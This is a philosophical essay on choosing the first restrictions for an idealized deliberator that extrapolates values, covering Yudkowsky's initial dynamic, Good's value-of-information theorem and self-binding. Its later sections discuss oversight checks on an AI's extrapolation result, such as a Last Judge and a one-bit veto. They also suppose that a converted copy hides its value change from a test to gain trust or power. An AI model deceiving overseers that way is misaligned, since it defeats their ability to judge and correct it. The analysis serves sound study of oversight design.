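### A beginning that can replace itself

Yudkowsky's own proposal relies on a similar power. He calls the procedure an AI would first use to work out what people want the "initial dynamic". The programmers have to make it satisfactory, but it need not be the best possible, because its most important task is to work out what procedure people would want in its place. The replacement might be a better way of extrapolating their wishes, a constitution, or some piece of code that extrapolates nothing. He compares the initial dynamic to an AI that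 starts out just clever enough to improve its own code.

This makes it especially important that the first procedure not lock anything in. Yudkowsky gives the example of a mild-sounding rule that people must compromise whenever their wishes conflict. Anyone who later wanted to abolish the rule would have to compromise with the people who wanted to keep it, and so might never get rid of it. He also rejects starting with an AI that carries out each individual's wishes separately. People could move from a collective procedure to separate ones, but once the AI had separated them, they would have no procedure for redesigning the rules for dealing with one another, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

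Permanently banning the novel would be a one-way step of this kind, and so would letting the altruist read it on his first day. A designer who wants to keep both options open has to postpone the novel, which is another argument for a cautious default.

The AI in Christiano's 2012 proposal needs initial assumptions about how likely different environments are. In an online discussion of the proposal, someone wondered whether the AI could ask the simulated person for better ones. Another participant replied with the general argument that the AI's initial principles should allow fundamental correction as the simulated person's research goes on, so they only have to be good enough for that research to succeed.

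This lowers the standard for r₀ considerably, but it is hard to know when a starting point is good enough. Another participant observed that a village fool would fail at the simulated person's task, and asked how anyone could be confident that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed.

### When the first restriction hides its own mistakes

Suppose a designer thinks studying propaganda makes people manipulative, and so chooses an r₀ that bars the deliberator from reading anything about methods of persuasion. The deliberator may repeal r₀ whenever it likes. It reads the famine history, which raises its weight on altruism to 0.9, and then the novel, which cuts it to 0.2. The report would have prevented most of the fall, but r₀ rules it out, so the deliberator does not know this and has no reason to repeal r₀.

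Suppose the deliberator later repeals the ban out of curiosity and reads the report. The weight stays at 0.2, because the report only works on someone who has not yet read the novel. The deliberator may now understand exactly what happened to it and not mind.

To correct a restriction, the deliberator needs permission to amend it, the ability to find a reason to do so while still restricted, and values that will lead it to act on that reason. The argument from the online discussion is sound if "allow fundamental correction" covers all three conditions, but a designer cannot easily check that they are met. To ensure that the deliberator can still find the right evidence, the designer would have to know what the mistake was, and could then fix it directly.

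Some safeguards do not require this knowledge. For example, the designer could give the deliberator a list of everything that r₀ bars, with the reason for each ban. The deliberator would then know that a report on persuasive fiction exists, and might ask to see it before starting a novel. For most subjects, listing them would do very little harm. If some idea were so dangerous that even a description of it did harm, the designer would have to leave it off the list, and if barring it was a mistake, that mistake would be as hard to discover as before.

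The designer could also make every ban lapse after a while unless the deliberator renews it, so that a mistaken ban could end without the deliberator finding a reason to lift it. But the correction might come too late. If the ban on the report lapses at step ten and the deliberator reads the novel at step two, the novel will have influenced the deliberator before the report becomes available. The designer would therefore also need to delay items that have large and lasting effects.

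Another option is an outside check, such as the "Last Judge" that Yudkowsky discusses, a person who would look at the outcome the AI predicts and either let it go ahead or stop it. A judge who had not lived under r₀ might well notice the change in an altruist whose weight fell from 0.8 to 0.2. But Yudkowsky doubts that people in the past should have a veto over the future. If Americans of 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea. A judge who sees only the outcome can tell that values have changed a lot, but not whether they have changed for the worse. Seeing what the deliberator had read, and in what order, would help, since the judge could then ask why it read the novel unprepared.

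With these safeguards, the repealable default seems the best of the four starting points, mainly because it relies least on anyone having correctly predicted what would go wrong. Its weak point is that the designer has to draw up the list of items to delay before the deliberator can object to it.

### Where the checking stops

Carlsmith explains why it is hard to satisfy the natural wish for a further process to check r₀ before the deliberator starts. Suppose what is valuable for him is whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies spending a thousand years on each step before approving it. Why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of approval? He pictures an army of copies who can't move until their supervisors arrive, and more supervisors can always be added. If he leaves one process unchecked, he can ask whether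 he would have wanted that process if he had thought about it more. He calls this the "problem of arbitrary non-idealization".

A test of whether people would approve of the process that shaped them would not help much, because successful brainwashing can pass it too. The problem comes from a theory of value in which the verdict determines what the person should value. Every arbitrary feature of the process that produced the verdict then helps to determine that as well. A shortage of time or computing power is not the whole problem, since a person with limited resources can sensibly rely on a process that is merely better than their present judgement.

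Carlsmith replies that people sometimes create a standard by choosing, instead of trying to match an existing one. Suppose someone believes that he should do whatever he would do with full information, and then he acquires full information. His belief now implies only that he should do whatever he would do in his present position, so he still has to decide. Carlsmith thinks that choices of this kind come up throughout reflection, including in decisions about which books, experiences and advisers to trust. The choice of r₀ would then be one of them. He also thinks that people can reject the selves that an idealized process produces. When a friend was upset by the thought that his own idealized self might be a villain, Carlsmith answered that the friend did not have to acknowledge that self's authority.

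Carlsmith suggests that a choice that creates a standard is, in a sense, infallible. One reader objected that this is the wrong word because, at some level, "correct" no longer applies, just as it would be odd to call someone's taste in food infallible. The reader's description seems better, and it makes it easier to see the worry that such a choice is arbitrary. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out answer to this worry, but he thinks the choice differs from picking one of two identical bales of hay, since the person making it is not indifferent between the options.

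If he is right, the checking can stop without anyone having found a perfect checker. But much of r₀ still rests on beliefs that could be false. A man who lifts the ban on the novel because he has confused it with a cookery book has made an ordinary mistake, and calling it a creative choice doesn't change that. The reply also works better when a person chooses for himself than when a designer writes r₀ for him, because the designer is then helping to create someone else's standard. So it seems wise to show the present person the default and the reasons for it, and to let him refuse or change it before the process starts, even though he may choose badly.

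### Whether deciding how to decide ever ends

If the present person has the final word on r₀, she has to decide how to choose it. She could trust her first reaction, list arguments or ask a friend, but she would then have to choose among those methods. Lin notes in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that the same problem arises for any decision. People usually stop after one or two rounds, and Lin asks what makes it rational to stop there.

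Economists face the problem when they try to model people who choose imperfectly because thinking takes effort. They might assume that such a person uses the best method of deciding, given that effort. But finding the best method takes effort too, and so does finding the best way to find it. Lipman set out to show that this regress does not make such models inconsistent.

In his main example, an agent has two options. One pays $100, and the other pays $200 unless a certain 500-digit number is prime, in which case it pays nothing. She can see the number, so in a sense she has all the information she needs, but she doesn't know what it implies. Before choosing, she could test the number on a computer, or first buy a book of algorithms if she is unsure how long the test would take. She may be unsure about the book as well.

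Lipman represents this as a hierarchy. D₀ is the set of actions, and S₀ is the set of possibilities that affect how good each action is. D₁ contains those actions and every plan for computing something about S₀ before acting. The agent may be uncertain about these plans, for instance about how much effort they take, so S₁ adds the possibilities relevant to them. D₂ contains every plan for investigating S₀ and S₁ together. In general, Dₙ₊₁ = D(Sⁿ), where Sⁿ combines all the possibilities up to level n and D(S) is the set of plans available for investigating S.

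The hierarchy closes when it reaches a set of options D with D = D(S), where S covers all the agent's uncertainty about the options in D. D then already includes every way she could think further. D is a fixed point, but it is a list of options and so differs from a self-ratifying restriction, which is a choice that someone would make again.

Going through all the finite levels does not always cover every available plan. For example, one plan might be to investigate something new from level 1, then from level 2, then from level 3, and so on without end. No finite level contains this plan, because each leaves out the later investigations, but the plan is available to someone who faces all the levels at once. The finite levels are enough if computations have only finitely many possible results, each computation draws on only finitely many levels, and there is a finite limit on the number of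 steps in a plan.

Without these conditions, Lipman continues past the finite levels to levels numbered by infinite ordinals, starting with ω, then ω+1 and so on. He has to assume that one computation can draw on at most b levels, where b may be infinite. If the agent could compute anything at all about S, she would have at least as many plans as S has subsets. A set always has more subsets than members, so S could not cover her uncertainty about all those plans.

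Now take a level α that, like ω, has no level immediately before it. Lipman proves that the hierarchy closes at α exactly when, for every plan d in D(S^α),

cf(α) > max(b, #H_d)

#H_d is the number of histories of results that the plan could produce, and cf(α) is the cofinality of α, the length of the shortest rising sequence of lower levels that has α as its limit. When the inequality holds, no plan can use enough lower levels to reach α, so every plan already belongs to some lower level. Lipman shows that #H_d can't exceed a bound that depends only on how many results a computation can have. For any bound, some level has a larger cofinality, so the hierarchy must close at some level.

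Lipman uses this hierarchy to show that a complete description of the agent's options exists, and then assumes that she takes the option that looks best to her. She never has to work through the hierarchy herself. Someone choosing r₀ can likewise treat "think about it for another week" as one of the possible restrictions, and choose it if it seems worth a week. She does not have to justify her method, and then her method of choosing methods, before she begins.

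The result is weaker than it may sound, because Lipman takes the agent's initial view of her options as given. That view might be badly mistaken, and the proof does not show how to construct the final list. He also points out that no plan can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so his result does not provide the complete check that Carlsmith could not find. Mongin (2000), in *Does optimization imply rationality*, by contrast takes the regress as a significant argument that someone can optimize without being rational. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, was still proposing a solution to the regress. Lipman has shown that an agent who acts on her present view can have taken every option for further thought into account, but Lin asks a separate question, which is whether she was rational to stop where she did.

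A further difficulty is that the deliberator's values can change along with its beliefs. Lipman's construction requires that adding new options not change the agent's view of the old ones. That is reasonable in his model, where the economist adds the options on paper and the agent sees nothing new. In a step-by-step scheme, adding a text to the menu may mean showing the deliberator a preview, which may change how it feels about everything else on the menu.

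The novel does more than computation does in Lipman's model, where the agent computes to learn how good her options are by a fixed standard. One could say that the altruist learns from the novel that he cared less about other people than he thought. His fall from 0.8 to 0.2 would then be a discovery, and Lipman's result would apply. But anyone who thinks the novel corrupted him will say that the standard changed. On that description, there are two selves with two different problems. The self at 0.8 can rank every plan, including plans that would change its values, and Lipman's argument shows that its list of options closes. The self at 0.2 also has a closed list, but may rank the same plans in the opposite order. Only the self at 0.8 exists at the start, when r₀ has to be chosen.

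## Deciding about information the deliberator has not seen

Once the first restriction applies, the deliberator has to decide whether to learn information it has not yet seen. To tell whether a book is corrupting, the altruist seems to need to know what it contains and how it would affect him. Reading it would tell him both, but if the book is corrupting, he will no longer have his original values by the time he finds out.

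In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. His proof assumes that learning doesn't change the agent's values, so it doesn't apply to the altruist, whose values might change as he reads. He can't rely on it to skip the previews and read everything on the menu.

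### Why free information can't hurt an agent with fixed values

Good was answering a puzzle the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. Someone who bets on a horse can estimate its chances from the choice of jockey alone, or from the jockey and many other facts. Ayer asked why we should prefer the better-informed estimate when each may be correct relative to its evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs Good's answer and finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson.

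Suppose an agent has to choose one of several acts Aⱼ and does not know which of several hypotheses Hᵢ is true. Choosing Aⱼ when Hᵢ is true has utility uᵢⱼ. If she chooses at once, the most she can expect is

maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

She could instead make a free observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on, and then choose the best act in the light of the result. In that case she expects

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

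Exactly one result will occur, so for each hypothesis the probabilities P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) add up to 1. The value of choosing at once is therefore the same as

maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

The last two expressions differ only in whether she picks an act before or after adding up the results. Picking separately for each result can't do worse, because she could always pick the same act every time. It does better unless some act is best whatever she observes. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare her to a government that may set a different tax regime in each state. Total income after tax can't be lower than under the best uniform regime, since each state gets the regime that is best for it. So she can't expect to do worse by observing first, although she may still do worse if the observation misleads her.

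Good's proof assumes that the observation is free and that making it doesn't affect which hypothesis is true. Ahmed and Salow count time and lost opportunities as costs, along with money. The proof also assumes the agent is certain that she will revise her beliefs by conditionalization, meaning that her probability for H after learning E will equal her earlier P(H | E). Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that an agent who is less than certain of this may be rationally required to refuse free information, even if her reasoning is perfect. Neth thinks nobody should be certain of it, since a stroke, for example, might damage a person's reasoning.

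Good's argument uses the same utilities uᵢⱼ in both calculations, so it assumes that the agent wants exactly the same things after the observation as before it. This assumption fails for the altruist, and it is easy to miss because it is built into the notation. Neth makes it explicit and sets aside cases in which learning changes what someone wants. If the egoist novel replaces u with different utilities u′, the later self will choose whatever is best by u′. The present self still evaluates that choice by u, and may expect less from it than from choosing at once. For this purpose, a later self with different values is a lot like another person, and Neth mentions that Good's argument also fails when one person decides whether someone else should learn something before choosing, as Good noted in 1974.

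One could rescue the theorem by counting a change of values as a cost, so that the novel is no longer free information. The theorem would then be true but wouldn't help the altruist, who needs to know how large the cost is.

### How much risk is worth taking

Suppose the altruist is deciding whether to fund a relief programme. By his present values, funding it is worth +10 if it works and −5 if it fails, and the odds are even. Not funding it is worth 0. If he has to choose now, the expected value of funding is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so he funds it. If he could first find out for free whether it will work, he would fund it only if it will work, and his expected value would be 0.5 × 10 = 5.

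Now suppose that finding out carries a chance q of turning him into someone who never funds anything, whether or not the programme works. By his present values, learning is then worth 5(1 − q), which is more than 2.5 only if q is below 0.5. This threshold depends on the details of the case, and the table shows the effect of changing one of them.

| Case | Value of choosing now | Value of learning if all goes well | Value of learning if it goes wrong | Learning pays while q is below |
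|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The information is right only 80% of the time | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.29 |
| He keeps his values but may take the answer the wrong way round | 2.5 | 5 | −2.5 | 0.33 |
| The changed self spends the money on something worth −20 | 2.5 | 5 | −20 | 0.1 |
| A failed programme is worth −15 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

In the last case he would not have funded the programme anyway, so he loses nothing by becoming someone who never does. The deliberator's situation is probably closer to the case in which the changed self does active harm. A corrupting item can affect every later step of the deliberation, so the damage isn't limited to one decision.

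The calculations also assume that the risk of a change is independent of whether the programme works. If the information changed him only in cases where the programme was going to work, learning would be worth 5 − 10q, and the limit in the original case would fall to 0.25. An item of information is more dangerous than its average effect suggests if it does its damage when the person's present values matter most.

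Information that affects a person's values can also be worth having. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange and see no advantage in sharing it. On reflection, the arborist realizes that he mainly wants the seeds, and the baker realizes that she mainly wants the rind, so dividing the orange suits both. The altruist might likewise realize that "funding the programme" covers two versions, one worth 6 to him and the other −1. If he had rated them together at the average of 2.5, he can now choose the one worth 6.

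London and Mohseni prove that this kind of reflection has positive expected value if the agent is really unsure what it will reveal and if

U₀(A) = E[U₁(A)]

Here U₀(A) is the value the agent now assigns to act A, and U₁(A) is the value it will assign after reflection. The agent may expect to change its mind, but not in any particular direction. The altruist who knows about the novel violates this condition, because he gives altruism a weight of 0.8 now and expects to give it 0.2 after reading the novel.

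That looks like a useful warning sign, but it does not prove that the novel is corrupting. If the altruist trusted his later self's judgment, he could lower the weight today and the condition would hold again. His refusal shows that he distrusts the change, perhaps wrongly. A slave owner who still approved of slavery but expected to condemn it after hearing from enslaved people would violate the condition too. London and Mohseni's result concerns commitments that the agent already endorses and can make more precise. They don't claim that it covers cases like these, and they treat transformative experiences as a separate problem.

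### What a preview can reveal

To use any of these limits, the altruist needs to estimate q without learning the item. A good preview can also raise his expected value considerably. Suppose q is 0.6 in the original case, so he expects 2 if he learns the item and 2.5 if he declines. Then he gets a free forecast of whether learning would change him. With probability 0.6 it would, so he declines and expects 2.5. With probability 0.4 it wouldn't, so he learns the item and expects 5. The forecast therefore raises his overall expected value from 2.5 to 3.5.

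But the preview might change him too. If it had its own chance s of turning him into someone who never funds anything, it would be worth 3.5(1 − s), and he should refuse it once s passed about 0.29. He needs some reason to think the previews he starts with are safe, though he doesn't need a preview of every preview.

A description by category is probably the safest place to start. "A novel about selfishness that many readers find persuasive" reveals very little of the novel, and the altruist can estimate q from the record of similar books. If one in ten had converted its readers, he might decide to read it. But this particular novel may convert everyone who opens it, and he could not tell that from the average for its category. Categories also group good and bad influences together. "Writing that turns readers against the customs of their own society" covers both abolitionist pamphlets and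 cult propaganda.

A forecast is more specific. In the notation of the earlier example, it gives the altruist an estimate of U(v, K, novel), his weight on altruism after reading. The estimate can be wrong because the forecaster has a poor model of him, or because hearing it changes how he reads. Suppose he would end at 0.2 if he read the novel without a forecast, but hearing one makes him resist, so that his final weight is 0.6 minus half the figure he hears. If the forecaster tells him 0.2, he will end at 0.5 and the forecast will be false. The only figure that comes true once he has heard it is 0.4. An honest forecaster has to allow for the effect of the forecast, which gives the forecaster some control over the result.

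A more detailed preview may reveal the item itself. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an online article, describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because she enjoys suspense. A plot summary would tell her who the villain is, and she would then rather read the biography. She is right to refuse the summary, even though it is free, because it would spoil the novel. A corrupting argument is a worse problem, because a fair summary of it is a shorter version of the same argument. Nobody can summarize a one-sentence argument without stating it. A summary should be safer for a novel that works by slowly building sympathy for its characters, because the summary would lack most of the novel's power.

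A preview of an experience tends to leave out what matters. A description of the bliss machine won't give anyone bliss, but it also won't convey what the bliss is like. When an item works through its content instead, a preview tends to give that content away.

Even a true preview can predictably mislead if it is vague. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of sixty directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance narrows the direction to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand points to an odd number, two of the three remaining possibilities are even, and vice versa. Suppose someone can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is odd, or for the same bet on even. Every time she looks, she will buy the losing bet. She knows this in advance, so she should not look. The example violates Good's assumption that the possible observations do not overlap.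 A preview that identified a book only as "close to these others" could fail in the same way if the most dangerous books closely resembled harmless ones.

### Copies, reversal and a single bit

A copy that learns the item and reports back, as in Gloor's mansion, avoids some of these problems because it has the full text or the full experience. But a copy that the novel has converted can still mislead the altruist without lying. If he asks whether the novel taught it something important, it will sincerely say yes. A copy that the novel had improved would say the same, so the answer barely helps him tell which kind of copy he has.

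He would do better to watch what the copy does. He could give it the same set of choices about charity before and after it reads the book, and do the same with another copy that reads an ordinary novel of the same length. If the first copy's choices change more, the book is probably the cause. The method fails if the copy guesses the purpose of the test and hides its change. A copy that had converted to some creed might do this to win another convert. An egoist copy may care less about what the altruist becomes, but it might well want his trust if that gave it power over the rest of the process.

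The altruist could also read the novel himself and arrange for someone to restore his earlier mind afterwards. He would then know the book first-hand for a while. But if he can choose whether to go back, and the book has moved him to 0.2, he will probably refuse, because he now thinks his earlier self was a fool. If the reversal is automatic, he returns to 0.8 and forgets the book. He keeps only what his other self wrote down, so he is back to relying on the report of someone with different values. Letting him remember the book would solve that problem, but the memory might convert him again.

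Reversal is more useful for experiences whose effects depend on habit or continued reward. After reversal, the user of the bliss machine might remember roughly what she felt but no longer crave it. It is doubtful that her memory would be accurate enough to judge by, for the reasons Sobel gave about remembering a life from a changed outlook.

A more drastic way to control a report is to cut it to one bit. Arbital discusses this as a check on the result of Yudkowsky's extrapolation procedure. Programmers who look at the result may catch a disaster, but they will also be tempted to override a good result they dislike. Looking at the inner workings is also dangerous, because the simulated future might contain things that hack the viewers' minds. The article suggests letting a single volunteer look and answer 1 for "proceed" or 0 for "stop", with nothing else reaching the programmers if the answer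 is 0. In its example, the volunteer is in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0.

If the altruist used the same arrangement for the novel, the copy could not pass on its argument or make a moving speech. It could still be converted, and a converted copy asked whether to proceed may answer 1. Limiting what the copy can send does not make its judgment more reliable. The Arbital article describes a related proposal in which an extrapolated version of the project's contributors votes for or against the result for all of humanity, after someone has removed any strategic thoughts about what would happen if they voted no. The altruist would likewise need to remove the copy's new wish to spread egoism, but he would already have to know which of its new wishes were corrupt.

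A narrower question works better. The altruist could ask for a 1 only if the copy's choices on a test fixed in advance showed that its weight on altruism had fallen by less than 0.3. That single bit is a crude forecast, but the copy's opinion of the book cannot influence it much. He also has to be careful about how often he asks, because twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities, which is enough to leak a short argument if he chooses the questions badly. Resubmitting altered versions of a rejected book is also risky. If the check wrongly passes one corrupting book in ten, the chance that at least one of ten altered versions gets through is about 65%, assuming the errors are independent.

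### Whose values should judge the change

All the figures for the relief programme use the altruist's present values, which is why never funding anything counts as 0. His converted self would calculate them differently. A better preview won't settle which calculation he should trust because, as Carlsmith points out, even an exact forecast of a change doesn't establish whether the change is an insight.

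The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a similar problem in 2014 about what she called transformative experiences. These teach a person something she could not have learned without them, and they change what she cares about most. One of Paul's examples is the choice to become a vampire. Existing vampires all say it is wonderful, but a human can't know what it would be like for her, and she knows that as a vampire she would have a vampire's preferences. Paul argues that she therefore cannot choose in the ordinary way, by imagining each outcome and deciding how much she would value it.

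Richard Pettigrew has replied that not knowing the value of an outcome is just another kind of uncertainty. The person can use what other people report to assign probabilities to the values it might have for her, and then maximize expected utility as usual. Paul objects that choosing from statistics about other people leaves out the person's own point of view on her life. That objection seems weaker for the deliberator, which has much better evidence than statistics about strangers if it can study copies of itself. Pettigrew also proposes handling the change in preferences by giving weight to the values of the person's different selves, which is harder to accept.

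Suppose that finding out about the relief programme is certain to convert the altruist. His present self scores that outcome at 0, but his converted self enjoys the money he keeps and scores the outcome at 10. If the converted self's values get weight w and the present self's get 1 − w, learning is worth 10w. When w exceeds 0.25, that beats the 2.5 he would get by funding the programme now. But utilities have no natural unit. Doubling all the converted self's scores leaves his preferences unchanged, yet it lowers the threshold for w to 0.125. The weights would therefore have no clear meaning without a common scale for the two selves.

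Even with a common scale, the weighting favors items that leave people very pleased with what they have become. The bliss machine would score extremely high, because its users value their time in it more than almost anything else. A deliberator that weighted its selves this way would be drawn to some of the items it had most reason to examine first.

Judging everything by present values avoids this, but if the altruist counts every loss of altruism as damage, he can never learn that he was too altruistic. It seems better for him to judge by his present standards for changing his mind than by his present weight on altruism. For instance, he might accept a change caused by an argument he could explain to a sceptic and reject one caused by repeated pleasure. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the information will stop him funding anything, and that he would accept the cause of the change in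 two thirds of those cases. If he treats an acceptable change as no loss, only the 20% chance of an unacceptable change counts against learning, which is then worth 5 × 0.8 = 4 instead of 2.

This fits the definition of corrupting information, and it also shows what he should look for in a preview. The size of the change matters less than its cause, so it would help to know whether the novel has the same effect on readers who already know how persuasive fiction works. But his standards may be bad. Someone raised in a cult, for example, may sincerely believe that no one should accept a change of mind unless the leader approves. A deliberator with standards like that should examine them before using them to refuse anything permanently. It could start with material about persuasion in general, which is less likely to convert it to any particular view.

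## Binding later selves

Suppose the altruist decides to put off the egoist novel until he has read the report on persuasive fiction. That decision protects him only if his later selves keep to it, and some of them may not want to. He could trust them, or he could bind them by making it impossible or less appealing to read the novel early.

### Ulysses and his crew

The standard example of binding is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens although their song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his orders while the song lasted. The social theorist Jon Elster analysed the story in a 1979 essay on what he called precommitment, or self-binding. Ulysses' choice is puzzling because people usually want more options. Elster notes in *Ulysses Revisited*, the opening chapter of a later book, that most people would rather have more money, more job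 options and more potential marriage partners.

Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, sets out Elster's definition. An earlier self commits itself if it does something that leaves a later self with only some of the options it would otherwise have. Doing so must also be easier and less burdensome than taking the preferred option later without the commitment. Ulysses meets both conditions, since letting the crew tie him up was much easier than hearing the song and sailing on by willpower. A penalty that leaves every option open falls outside this definition, though it can have much the same effect.

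The ropes worked because the song stopped affecting Ulysses once the ship had passed. They would not help the altruist, who would still be an egoist when someone untied him. A closer parallel is the wax that Ulysses put in his rowers' ears, because it kept them from hearing the song.

Political writers had often described constitutions as a society's way of binding itself, but the historian Jens Arup Seip objected that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) calls this too stark, but now finds it more accurate than treating constitutions as mainly a form of self-binding. He notes that Ulysses did both, since he had himself bound and also stopped his crew's ears with wax. An altruist who keeps the novel from all his successors may be binding himself or binding others, depending on how much of him survives in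 them.

### When to overrule a later self

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. Both give orders, and the one at the mast gave his more recently. One answer is that the earlier Ulysses correctly predicted that the later one would steer towards the Sirens and die, and presumably neither wants to die. The crew can therefore obey the earlier Ulysses without deciding whose values are better.

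Verbeek separates this kind of case from a harder one. His Ulysses works in an office and plans to go home to Penelope, but has to pass a bar called the Sirens, where his friends will call him over. He may expect to give in while still judging that he ought to go home. Or he may expect his preferences to change, so that he will judge the bar to be better without any lapse in his reasoning. Elster recommends the same precautions in both cases, such as taking another route home. But in the first case Ulysses predicts a mistake that his later self would recognize, whereas in the second he overrules a preference and needs a reason for doing so.

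Verbeek thinks Ulysses can have a reason to bind his later self. Choices made at the last minute, with friends shouting, are prone to error, so Ulysses has grounds to doubt that his later preference will reflect what each option is worth. Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls "totally yucky", has no such grounds. He has seen what happens to slightly older boys and expects the same to happen to him. What is good for an 11-year-old may not be good for a 16-year-old, so Verbeek advises him not to commit himself to anything.

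To claim authority over his later self, the altruist needs evidence that the change will be a bad one, not just a prediction that the two will disagree. In many familiar cases, the evidence is that the later self will be angry, drunk or excited. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) discusses the traditional claim that precommitment is a cold decision meant to prevent hot ones. That contrast doesn't fit the novel very well, since someone who finished it a year ago may be as calm as the altruist who tried to stop him.

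### The Russian nobleman

In 1984, Derek Parfit described a case of a calm change of mind, which Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) reproduces. A young Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think he has ceased to exist.

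Suppose he does change his mind and asks her to consent. Normally, someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it, so his request would free her. But if the man who received the promise no longer exists, nobody can release her. *Parfit and the Russians* explains that Parfit used this case to illustrate how his account of personal identity affects the concept of promising.

The generosity of the young man's plan may be the only reason we are tempted to side with him. Imagine another young landowner, who has seen friends turn socialist and fears that he will too. He signs a document that keeps the land in the family, makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it, and tells her that loyalty to his ancestors is essential to him. Years later, moved by the poverty of the peasants, he asks her to let him revoke the document. Most people who sided with the socialist would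 probably want her to agree. Since both men made the same declaration about who they were, that declaration can't be what gives the socialist his authority.

A better argument for the socialist is that he has good reason to distrust whatever is likely to change his mind. A man who is about to own vast estates has an obvious motive to decide against giving them away. His wife could later ask him why he changed his mind. If he had learned that peasants on a neighbouring estate lost their new land to moneylenders within a year, he would have a reason that his younger self could accept. If he just said that everyone grows out of socialism, she would have a much stronger case for keeping her promise.

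An idealized deliberator's earlier self has a stronger case for binding its later selves than the young Russian does. The older nobleman has to live without the land, so he can complain that the arrangement is unfair to him. A deliberator's later selves are hypothetical, and their verdict is meant to guide an actual person who is usually more like the deliberator at the start. A ban does not make the later selves' lives worse unless someone simulates them in enough detail for them to have lives of their own. But they can still object that they have learned something, and the earlier self should take that objection seriously, because learning is the reason for having a deliberator.

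### Controlling a later self by staying ignorant

An earlier self can also influence a later one by limiting what the later self knows, without removing any of its options. Seneca tells how Julius Caesar, after winning the civil war, found letters to his rival Pompey from men who seemed to have been neutral or hostile. Caesar burned the letters to avoid becoming angry. He could still have punished the men, but the letters could no longer provoke him.

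In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) model a more systematic version. Their agent decides whether to consume something that affects her future welfare. She does not know how large the effect is but can learn about it for free. Her preferences are time-inconsistent, so what she now wants her later self to do may differ from what that self will want. She also can't commit in advance to what she will consume or learn.

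Carrillo and Mariotti treat an agent's successive selves as players in a game, where each self acts on its current beliefs and anticipates how later selves will respond. They find that each self may stop learning once its beliefs reach certain values, which they call strategic ignorance. They also show that every equilibrium with strategic ignorance is better for the agent's successive selves than the one in which they learn everything.

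A simple example shows how free information can do harm. An indulgence gives a benefit of 1 now and, with probability p, a loss of 3 later. The earlier self counts both at full weight, so it values the indulgence at 1 − 3p and wants to abstain when p exceeds 1/3. The later self makes the choice and counts the later loss at half weight, so it values the indulgence at 1 − 1.5p and abstains only when p exceeds 2/3.

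Suppose that p is 0.7. The later self abstains, as the earlier self wants, and the earlier self's payoff is 0. Now suppose that a free signal would move p to 0.5 or 0.9 with equal chance. At 0.9 the later self still abstains. At 0.5 it indulges, which the earlier self values at 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The signal therefore changes the earlier self's expected payoff from 0 to

0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.25

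The earlier self prefers not to receive the signal. Good's theorem does not apply, because the self that chooses after the signal uses different weights. If the earlier self could force the later one to abstain, the signal would do no harm.

More information might also solve the problem. Suppose the signal showed for certain whether the cost would follow. There is a 30% chance that it wouldn't, in which case the later self would indulge with the earlier self's approval, for a payoff of 1. Otherwise the later self would abstain. The earlier self's expected payoff would be 0.3, which is better than staying ignorant. Partial information can be worse than either full information or none, so a deliberator should be careful with vague previews.

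In the original example, the later self would like to see the partial signal, which is worth 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 to it. The selves in Carrillo and Mariotti's model can all gain from ignorance because most of them have successors whose impatience they would like to restrain. People turn down free information in experiments, though not always for this reason.

The altruist's problem differs because the novel would change his values rather than his patience. Suppose the cost of 3 falls on other people, and he multiplies it by his weight on altruism. With a weight of 0.8, he counts the cost as 2.4 and abstains when p exceeds about 0.42. After he reads the novel, his weight falls to 0.2 and he counts the cost as 0.6. That is less than the benefit of 1, so he indulges even if he is certain that others will suffer. Hiding p from him would not change his decision, so the earlier self has to keep him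 away from the novel or make the choice for him.

The two selves also agree on less than impatient selves do. Impatient selves may all want their successors to be more patient, so they may all welcome the same rule. A committed egoist, however, does not want his successors to be more altruistic. If the altruist bans the novel, the egoist will never exist, so he won't object to the ban, but he also won't be able to point out what the altruist got wrong.

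### Five forms of binding

If the altruist decides to bind his later selves, he can do so in at least five ways. Each prevents one kind of error but makes another harder to correct.

| Form of binding | Error it prevents | Error it can lock in |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | A later self reads a corrupting item | The ban was a mistake |
| Delay after each request | A later self gives in to a passing temptation | A helpful item arrives too late |
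| Consent of several selves | One careless or converted self changes the rules | The selves share a prejudice, or one of them blocks a good change |
| Expiry date | A mistaken ban lasts forever | A later self reads a corrupting item before it is ready |
| Repeal on stated grounds | A later self lifts a ban for a bad reason | The earlier self failed to foresee a good reason |

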